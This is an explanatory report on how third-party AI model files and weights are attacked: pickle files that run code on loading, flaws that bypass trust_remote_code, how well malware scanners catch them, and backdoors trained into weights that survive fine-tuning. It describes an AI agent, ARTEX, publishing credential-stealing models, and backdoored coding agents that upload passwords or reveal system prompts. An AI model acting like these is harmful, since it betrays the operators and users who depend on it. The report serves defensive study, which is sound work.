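# Attacks on third-party AI model components and how security frameworks classify them

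## What third-party model components are and where they can be attacked

A third-party model component is an AI model, or a part shipped with one, made outside the organization that uses it. Organizations that use AI seldom train a model from scratch. They download one, adapt it to their work and build it into their software. An attacker who tampers with a component before the download doesn't need to break into the organization's network, because the organization's own staff will bring the component in. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, and they knew of such attacks on ordinary software long before they saw them in AI.

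Many components come from a model hub, a public site where people publish models for others to download. Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for sharing models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads. Each model on the site has a repository, which is roughly a folder with a history of its changes. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The analyst firm theCUBE Research puts the number in January at 2.43 million, but reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads and that about 86% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

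How much developers rely on these files is harder to measure because nobody counts the products that contain them. In a survey of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had 13 million users and that over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts, though an account is weak evidence of use. Alibaba said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, but automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate such counts. Derived models are better evidence because someone has to build each one. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's latest figures. In research, three times as many papers at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences used only downloadable models as used only closed ones.

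### From the publisher to the company

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort claims letters. A publisher trains the model on a large body of text and uploads it to the hub. The original may need more memory than an ordinary machine has, so intermediaries, such as volunteers and small firms, often publish quantized copies. These copies store each number in the model at lower precision, commonly in a single-file format called GGUF.

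Such copies can be more popular than the originals. Around the end of October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 recent downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own release of its V4.1 Flash model, and 1.38 million for a quantized GGUF copy made by another group. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong with that copy, but everyone who chose it was trusting both DeepSeek, which trained the model, and the group that converted it.

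At the insurer, a developer picks a model and loads it with a line or two of code. A program called the loader downloads the model's files, reads them into memory and prepares them to run. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loader takes whatever is on the repository's main branch at the time unless the developer names a particular version. The files may therefore differ from the ones a colleague checked the day before. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case perhaps a few thousand old claims.

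*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the remaining steps. The company evaluates the model, optimizes it for daily use and connects it to other software, such as a document store or an email system.

An attacker can tamper with the model at points all along this path. A dishonest publisher can build a flaw into the original model, and a converter can add one to a copy. Someone who steals the publisher's password can replace just one file. By the time the model is answering letters at the insurer, the insurer's staff may have no record of who handled it.

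### What the download contains

The claims model arrives as a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The weights are useless alone, and Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to its Transformers library, describes how the loader turns them into a working model. The loader first reads the configuration, a short file that gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts. It uses these to build the architecture, the sequence of mathematical operations applied to every input, with random or empty values in place of the weights. It then opens the weight files and loads each block of numbers into the part of the architecture with the matching name. A very large model comes in several weight files, with an index that lists which file holds which block.

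The code for a model's architecture normally comes from the library, which the developer installed separately. Some publishers design architectures that the library does not include and ship their own Python code with the model. The loader runs this code only if the developer turns on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face advises developers to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

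Other components run each time someone uses the model. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, since the model can calculate only with numbers. It also turns the model's output from numbers back into text. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, with markers to show who is speaking. Düzgün notes that the software running the model runs this program on the conversation before every reply, and that the result need not appear in the chat window. A GGUF file contains all these parts. It starts with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template, followed by a table describing the blocks of weights and then the weights.

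The insurer might also download an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behavior. The two often come from different publishers, and the loader combines them.

| Part | When it takes effect | What an attacker can gain by altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | While the loader builds the model | A wrongly built model, or a pointer to custom code |
| Custom Python code | During loading, and often during use | Anything the developer's own account can do |
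| Weights | In every calculation; in some file formats, also on opening | Changed behavior; in those formats, code that runs |
| Tokenizer | On every input and output | Words swapped on the way in or out |
| Chat template | Before every reply | Instructions that the user does not see |
| Adapter | In every calculation, once attached | Much the same as with weights, from a far smaller file |

Weights have two entries because they can be saved in different serialization formats, which are ways of writing a model to a file. The older pickle format can contain instructions that run when the loader opens the file, while safetensors contains only numbers and their descriptions.

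### Two kinds of harm

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn statistical patterns from data, and of defenses against them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these attacks from conventional attacks on computers and platforms, which they leave to older security taxonomies. A downloaded model can do harm through either kind of attack.

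In the conventional case, the download contains code that runs on the user's computer. The insurer's model might sort letters well, while the file it came in starts a program that copies passwords using the developer's permissions. The damage can be done within seconds of loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

In the other case, the model does what the attacker wants without any malicious code running. The loader works correctly, and the files contain only what such files normally contain. The model might approve claims it should flag, or write software with a security hole. The harm falls on whoever relies on the output, perhaps months later.

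An attacker can poison a model by tampering with the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning, or with the model itself, usually its weights, which is called model poisoning. Some poisoned models perform worse or are biased on one subject. A more troublesome result is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a word, pattern or condition the attacker chose). An insurer's claims model with a backdoor could pass every test the insurer runs on ordinary letters and still approve any letter that contains the trigger.

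National security agencies also separate the two harms. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from March 2026 also signed by agencies including American, British and Japanese ones, treats malicious code in a model package and model poisoning as separate risks and gives buyers a question to ask about each. The distinction matters because defences against malicious code may not work against poisoning. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, so it won't detect a weight file in which only some numbers have been changed. Running the model on an isolated machine limits what harmful code can reach, but a wrong decision about a claim still leaves the machine as part of the model's normal output.

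One attack can also cause both harms. A model connected to tools may be able to run commands, so an attacker who controls the model's behavior could also control a computer. In some of the malicious files that Düzgün found, the model's replies included a request for the user to start a hidden program.

### Why weights cannot be read for flaws

A reviewer can check ordinary software by reading its source code. If a programmer had added a rule to approve every letter containing a secret phrase, a patient reviewer could find it, even if the programmer had tried to disguise it. A model's weights can't be read this way. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion of them, each a number with no name, comment or meaning of its own. The model processes each token by multiplying and adding with billions of these numbers, and its behavior comes from their combined effect. A backdoor can consist of many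 small changes to the weights, none larger than the differences that normal training produces.

Comparing a model with a clean original shows that its weights have changed, but not what the changes do. Any fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference does not by itself indicate tampering.

Model weights are like compiled software that comes without its source code. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and a record of how the publisher used it, which publishers rarely supply. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with its full data recipe. Without the training data, a buyer cannot check it for poisoning.

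According to the joint guidance, changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. Testing can also miss a backdoor, because a tester sees it only by happening on the trigger. If the trigger is a particular run of three tokens and the tokenizer has a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible runs. Trying all of them at a million per second would take more than a hundred years, and a real trigger may be longer, or may be a condition such as a date or a topic. Practical detection methods therefore search for indirect signs of a backdoor.

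Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that exist for some cryptographic methods. The evidence for most defenses is that they worked in experiments, and a new attack can defeat them.

### Three questions to ask of any attack

The names for these attacks overlap. "Backdoor" describes an effect, "data poisoning" a method and "supply chain compromise" a route, so all three can apply to one incident, and two reports of it may seem to describe different incidents. It helps to ask which part the attacker altered, how that part reached the victim, and what effect it has.

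Suppose the insurer's model begins to recommend one repair firm whenever a letter mentions a broken windshield. The cause could be the weights, an adapter or the chat template, and the replies would look the same to staff in each case. A developer could fix a bad template in minutes by replacing it with a clean one, but fixing bad weights would require finding another copy of the model and repeating the fine-tuning.

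The attack's route determines who else is affected. If a thief took over the publisher's account, everyone who downloaded the model after the takeover is affected, except companies that had pinned their download to an earlier version. If the developer downloaded an imitation from an account with a similar name, the publisher's real customers are safe. The attack's effect determines whether the insurer has to search its computers for intruders or reopen claims that the model has already judged.

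A threat framework is a published scheme that names and groups attacks so that the people who discover, report and defend against them can use the same terms. Organizations can also check their defenses against its list of attacks, which is why the joint guidance matches the risks it describes to entries in the NIST taxonomy where possible.

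## Model files that run code when they are loaded

A computer follows instructions to turn a file back into a working model. In most newer formats, those instructions are part of the loader, and the file contains only data. A file in the older pickle format contains its own instructions, and Python runs them regardless of who wrote them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

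### How a pickle file runs commands

Pickle is the built-in way to save objects in Python, the main language for machine learning. It can save almost anything a Python program holds in memory, from a list of numbers to a trained model, because it records the steps needed to rebuild the object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these steps are instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, which runs them in order. The machine keeps a stack of values that each instruction can add to or take from.

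For one layer of the insurer's claims model, the instructions might have this effect:

1. Import the function that builds a block of weights. The file gives the function's name, and the machine fetches the function from the software on the computer.
2. Put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the shape of the block and the place where its numbers are stored.
3. Call the function with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
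4. Save the result under the layer's name and go on to the next layer.
5. Stop, and give the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

The format does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating system commands and supply a command as its argument. The command runs when the machine reaches that instruction, before anyone has used the model's weights, and it has all the permissions of the developer who opened the file. The remaining instructions can still build a normal model, so the developer may notice nothing.

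A malicious model file doesn't need to contain a model. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) report finding a 10.2-kilobyte file on Hugging Face that was presented as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights. The file held one function call, which gave someone at a remote address a command line on the victim's computer.

Developers can't always tell from a file's name that it contains pickle. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, stores pickle instructions in an archive with the weights, and files from other scientific libraries can also contain them. Security researchers have warned about opening untrusted pickle files since 2011, but the format was convenient and spread with PyTorch.

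Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader by default allows these files to use only a short list of functions and rejects any file that uses others. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, this restricted loader rejected all 84 malicious files in their collection, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one file that the loader would reject.

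A developer who needs such a model can turn the restriction off, and some libraries turn it off automatically. One is flair, a library for analyzing text, whose English model for finding names has had over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues built a replacement loader that analyzes each library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It also stopped all 84 malicious files and refused fewer harmless ones, though it still refused 51, or one in five.

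In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) have since bypassed PyTorch's restricted loader as well, in what they believe is the first attack to do so. The loader still blocks the ordinary malicious files found on hubs, so there is little reason to switch it off for a file from a stranger.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is structured text with an entry for each block of weights, giving the block's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its bytes start and end. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

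The loader reads the header, finds each block and copies it into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker who edits the file can change the numbers but cannot make the loader run a command. Independent security auditors have reviewed the format, and Kellas and colleagues regard it as secure.

That protection applies only to opening the safetensors file itself. The weights in it may still contain a backdoor, and other files in the repository may be unsafe. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. Opening that file is as risky as opening a pickled model.

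Conversion is also risky, because a program has to open the untrusted pickle file. Researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit Hugging Face's conversion service this way. GGUF files also hold data rather than instructions for Python, although Düzgün found some with a Windows program appended after the weights.

### Code that comes with the repository

An attacker can also put ordinary Python code in the repository and get the loader to run it. The model's configuration can contain an `auto_map` entry, which matches parts of the model to Python files in the same repository. If the developer has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the loader downloads and imports those files, which runs the code in them. This happens before the loader reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors does not prevent it.

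The setting only records the developer's consent. It doesn't examine the code or limit what the code can reach. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) describes how users trust the hub's interface and defaults, the hub trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors expect the hub to isolate and verify what they upload. At the insurer, then, the developer who types `trust_remote_code=True` may be the only person who considers whether the code is safe.

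A developer who reads the code should also pin the download to the version they read. Otherwise the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can replace the code, and the developer's earlier consent to run it will apply to the new files.

### Flaws that bypassed the setting

Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run a repository's code only when the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. In 2026 researchers reported several flaws in those libraries that let the code run with the setting off.

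The most serious flaw of this kind for language models was in transformers, the library most developers use to load them. The library let a model's configuration supply a setting meant for internal use. This setting selects the software that calculates attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. An attacker could use the setting to bring in outside code, which ran when a developer loaded the model in the normal way. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* puts the exposure at about six months, from August 2025 to March 2026.

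Pluto Security reports that the flaw affects only versions from 4.56.0 onward, on computers that also have the add-on package `kernels`. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate because the company identified the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Upgrading to 5.3.0 removes the flaw in either case.

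According to a news report reposted on longform.social, Hugging Face quietly fixed the flaw in March, but vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations when the flaw became public. A reposted article is weak evidence for an exact share, but it is plausible that many users were slow to upgrade when nobody had told them the update mattered for security.

A second flaw in transformers affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the loader read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the repository's configuration and used it when loading another part of the model. An attacker's setting in the repository could therefore override the developer's choice not to run remote code.

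The security firm Zafran found related flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, which has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them all to the library checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. In one case, the two steps looked for the code in different ways, so the check missed a file that the loader then ran. In another, the library requested the repository's files twice, and an attacker who changed them in the 0.3 seconds between the requests could add code after the check. In a third, the library skipped the check when loading a copy already on the computer.

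Zafran reported the first two on March 19. Hugging Face's fix moved the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which it says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions and fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels`, or everything before 5.3.0 according to OSV; fixed in 5.3.0 (March 2026) |
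| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers | 5.2.0, when loading LightGlue models |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | Versions before 0.38.0; fixed in 0.38.0 (May 1, 2026) |

An organization that relies on the setting therefore also has to keep its libraries up to date. Loading unfamiliar models on a machine that holds no passwords or keys is safer still, because an attacker who exploits an unreported flaw there would gain much less.

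### An AI agent's campaign in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the security firm JFrog described a set of fake models that an AI agent called ARTEX had published on Hugging Face that day. ARTEX uses a language model to carry out attacks. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported, based on research by the firm Check Point, that criminals were already using ARTEX to steal credentials and signing certificates.

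ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a new account that published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. The account borrowed the name of a well-known model but did not impersonate its publisher. The program could start through `auto_map` and Python files, through two pickle files, or through a chat template that tried to break out of the software that runs templates.

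Once running, the program collected the computer's environment variables, settings where operators often keep passwords and keys. It also looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. It then uploaded this data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Many attackers send stolen data to their own servers, which a company's network may block or flag, but a company that downloads models from Hugging Face already allows traffic to that site.

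Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on the machine that had built it. The test sent the agent's own secrets to Hugging Face, including its OpenAI key, a database password and its task list. JFrog learned from these secrets that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller and was also operating a phishing server. JFrog is highly confident that the campaign came from an ARTEX task, but it has not identified the person directing the agent.

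The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loader would handle their tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it released "mistral-7b-utterance" under a new account name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Its code searched for particular folders and databases, which suggests that the operator was targeting one specific model-serving platform.

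Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from a real victim, which is good evidence that the theft failed, because stolen data would have gone to repositories that JFrog could examine. It is weaker evidence that nobody loaded the models, because the program could have run on a server that could not upload to Hugging Face.

Existing defaults would have stopped most of the first model's attempts. PyTorch 2.6 and later block its pickle files, and transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment that stops the template attack, although some other model servers don't restrict templates this way. The Python files could run only if a developer turned on `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup also advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have blocked the upload of the stolen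 credentials.

### How common pickle and malicious files are

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% had models only in pickle format. Qin and colleagues applied nearly the same popularity threshold to 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3%.

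Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age, including many from before safetensors existed, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. The lower figure, from the new repositories, reflects what publishers do now, but organizations still use many older models. Even among the new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based models, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

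Malicious models predate the recent studies. In February 2024, JFrog reported about a hundred on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. A year later, the firm ReversingLabs found two models that used a technique it named nullifAI. Hugging Face's scanner could not read the files properly and did not flag them as unsafe, but Python could still run the harmful instructions inside.

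The best source for a recent rate of malicious models is a scan by Ali and Case. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model in an isolated process and records its system calls. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 for that hub. The harmful code ran when the model was loaded in 22 cases and when someone used the model in the other 19.

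Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the tiny fake Qwen2 model, which stayed up for three days without a warning from any of the platform's scanners and had 108 downloads. The other was disguised as an adapter, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses. Many of the remaining 39 may be test files from security researchers, who often upload them to Hugging Face. Users can't easily tell test files from malware, and test files still run code that users didn't ask for.

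Ali and Case continued the scan until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, again including two with real malware. One of those two had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. That many downloads of an unknown model in an hour probably came from automated systems, which makes download counts a poor guide to the number of victims.

### How well scanners find them

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it imports against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist, which names functions known to be dangerous. Fickling uses an allowlist of functions considered safe and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list.

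Ali and Case tested these scanners and a fourth, ModelAudit, on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. They then ran the scanners on the 41 malicious models from their own search.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, 2025 collection | Harmless files flagged, 2025 collection | Malicious models caught, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
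| PickleScan | 79 of 84 (94%) | 16 of 252 (6%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 of 84 (2%) | 252 of 252 (100%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 (98%) | 91 of 252 (36%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

ModelScan and PickleScan did far worse on the newer models. This may be partly because 82 of the 84 malicious files in the older collection came from the results of earlier scanners, so it contains the kinds of file that scanners could already find. The newer models used functions missing from the lists, or came in packaging that the scanners couldn't open.

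Fickling's odd results arose instead because it could not read the archives that PyTorch produces, which are common in the older collection. Using a larger test set and their own set-up, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it managed to scan, but flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones. It missed few malicious files because it flagged nearly everything, so its warnings were of no use.

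False alarms are a serious problem because malicious files are so rare. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face and got 565 alarms. They checked the alarms by hand and confirmed eight malicious models. A reviewer would have had to examine about 70 flagged files to find each one.

Hugging Face's own labels show the same difficulty. Among the recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied, 8,859 had a scan result from the hub, which labeled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image recognition models that used an ordinary Python function to look up part of an object. Attackers can use the same function, so a list must either permit it and miss some attacks or ban it and flag harmless models.

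Two newer tools try to determine how a file uses a function. One of them, Qin and colleagues' scanner DITTO, works through the pickle instructions without running any that could do harm. It then uses a language model to check whether the relevant steps belong to the normal rebuilding of a model. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones.

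Those results come from a test set that DITTO's developers assembled, and they depend on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. The developers tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

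ModelShield monitors what happens when the model runs, so it doesn't need a list of functions. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran code that did no harm, such as printing a message. Others were broken, needed software that the test machine lacked, or would work only on Windows. The Windows-only files show the method's weakness, because a file that does nothing on a Linux test machine may still attack a developer's Windows laptop.

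The 41 models from the 2026 search don't show how accurate ModelShield is, because ModelShield found them. A fairer test is the eight malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed from the other scanners' alarms, and ModelShield had found five of those. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds to scan a typical model, while ModelScan takes two or three. Ali and Case recommend using both scanners that read a file and scanners that run it, since reading a file can reveal code that never runs during a test, and running it can reveal harm that no list covers.

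## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

Scanning files and isolating machines do not stop an attacker who has trained the model itself to misbehave. The attacker needs no special software to plant such a backdoor, because the model learns it from examples, just as it learns everything else.

### The attacker's training objective

A training program shows the model examples, measures its errors as a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that number. For one example, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

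Suppose an attacker wants the insurer's claims model to approve every letter that contains a trigger. The attacker collects ordinary letters with correct labels, copies some of them, inserts the trigger into the copies and labels every copy "approve". The attacker then trains the model to minimize

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_trigger(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the model's weights. L_clean is the average loss on the ordinary letters with their correct labels, and L_trigger is the average loss on the copies with the attacker's labels. The positive number λ sets the weight of L_trigger relative to L_clean. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights both terms equally. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts a weight on the clean term in one version, which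 is equivalent to weighting the trigger term. The objective also works for an adapter, where the attacker trains only the added weights.

An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data cannot set λ. Adding more poisoned examples has much the same effect as raising it, since they then make up more of the total loss.

The model keeps its normal accuracy because any change to the weights that makes it worse at ordinary letters raises the first term, L_clean, so training discourages such changes. The two goals also conflict very little. The desired answer for each letter depends on whether it contains the trigger, so the model can satisfy both goals if it can detect the trigger.

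*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains a backdoor in terms of two networks side by side. One does the normal task, the other looks for the trigger, and a final step chooses between their answers. An attacker can't add a second network to a design the customer has specified, but training can fit both jobs into the weights of a single network. When Gu and colleagues examined a backdoored image model, they found three groups of neurons (small units of calculation) that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

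Attackers try to keep a backdoored model's accuracy normal, but they can fail. When Zhan and colleagues put a backdoor into a 30-billion-parameter coding model, it went from solving 101 of 300 test problems to solving 20, a drop that anyone comparing the backdoored copy with the original would have noticed.

### BadNets and the traffic signs

The subtitle of *BadNets* identified the "machine learning model supply chain" as vulnerable. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, and one who downloads a trained model and adapts it. They tested both cases on systems that recognize traffic signs.

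They trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant a backdoor, they added copies of training images with a picture about the size of a sticky note pasted onto each sign, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They made three such detectors, one triggered by a yellow square, one by a picture of a bomb and one by a picture of a flower.

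An honestly trained detector averaged 90.0% accuracy on ordinary signs, and the three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When the trigger was present, the backdoored detectors misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

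Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 88.3% for the clean detector but 76.3% for the one with the bomb trigger, a gap that doesn't show in the averages. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

For the second case, Gu and colleagues took the role of a user who downloads the American detector. They retrained it on only clean images of Swedish signs, which come in five classes.

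| Swedish detector made from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored detector with its trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The original attack, which made the detector misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs, could not carry over to a detector with new classes. The Swedish detector was still sensitive to the sticker, which lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a clean detector. Amplifying the trigger neurons before release made the effect much stronger but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs. The 25% drop that *BadNets* reports in its abstract comes from this amplified version.

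The user in this experiment retrained only the last three layers, as was common for image models. The trigger neurons were in an earlier layer, so the retraining didn't change them. Fine-tuning a language model often changes all its weights, which makes a backdoor less likely to survive.

### What fine-tuning does to a backdoor

The insurer will fine-tune its downloaded model on old claims, none of which contain the trigger. Whether this weakens the backdoor depends on how the two goals pull on the weights. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. After one step of clean fine-tuning, the loss on triggered inputs changes by approximately

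ΔL_trigger ≈ −η · (g_trigger · g_clean)

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and the bracket is the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the user's own training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the training wears it away. If the trigger is unrelated to anything in the user's data, the product may be near zero, and the backdoor simply stays.

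*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used this approximation to design a backdoor that would survive fine-tuning. The attack targeted BERT, a language model that developers widely fine-tuned to classify text. Its triggers were rare words, whose internal representations hardly change during fine-tuning because the words seldom appear in the training data. The attack added a penalty to the objective whenever the two gradients pointed in opposite directions. It also replaced each trigger word's representation with the average representation of ten words associated with the desired answer, such as "great" for a positive review.

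The attackers in these experiments either had the victim's fine-tuning data or used data from a similar task. In both cases, the trigger made the model classify every negative film review as positive after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews was within a percentage point of a clean model's. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time on toxic comments. Company names such as Airbnb and Nvidia also worked as triggers, so a firm could in principle use this attack to make a model classify negative reviews of it as positive.

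Spam filters were harder to attack. The best attack that left the filter usable got about 58% of triggered spam through, perhaps because a spam email has many other signs of being spam. Kurita and colleagues also found that when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%, though the model's accuracy also fell slightly.

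Later experiments on generative models confirm that the attacker's preparation greatly affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to respond with a refusal when a film review contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models as a user would, first on clean reviews and afterwards on programming and mathematics. Plain backdoors mostly disappeared, but backdoors whose triggers they had chosen to align the two gradients kept 99% to 100% of their effect.

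Zhan and colleagues tested a more damaging backdoor on coding agents, models that can run commands as well as write text. A comment in a code file triggered the agent to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer in their test fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on clean records of successfully completed tasks. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software surrounded it, but had none of the developer's data.

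| Model | User's training | Attack success afterwards, plain backdoor | Attack success afterwards, hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Kurita and colleagues) | Film reviews, at a higher learning rate | 40% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion (Cui and colleagues) | Film reviews, then code and mathematics | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Coding tasks | 8% | 21% |
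| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Coding tasks | 20% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Coding tasks | 7% | 37% |

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, all the backdoors worked on every triggered test before the developer's training began. Clean fine-tuning therefore removes most of a plain backdoor and much less of a hardened one. Success also depends on where the trigger appears. When it was at the first possible place in the agent's work, the plain backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded only 2% of the time, and the hardened one 34%. Even a 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can plant the comment in many files, since one successful upload exposes the passwords.

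Users can also protect a backdoor without meaning to. When they teach a model a new task, they often mix in old examples so that it keeps its earlier skills. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning without old examples reduced attack success to 67%, while mixing in clean film reviews brought it back to 100%. The attacker had tied the backdoor to the model's skill at the old task, which the reviews preserved.

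Some backdoors that survive fine-tuning have triggers that a person could not spot in the text. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's private instructions. Fine-tuning the model to sort news stories, an unrelated task, reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean model, so the insurer's usual accuracy tests would not have detected a problem.

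### Safety training and reinforcement learning

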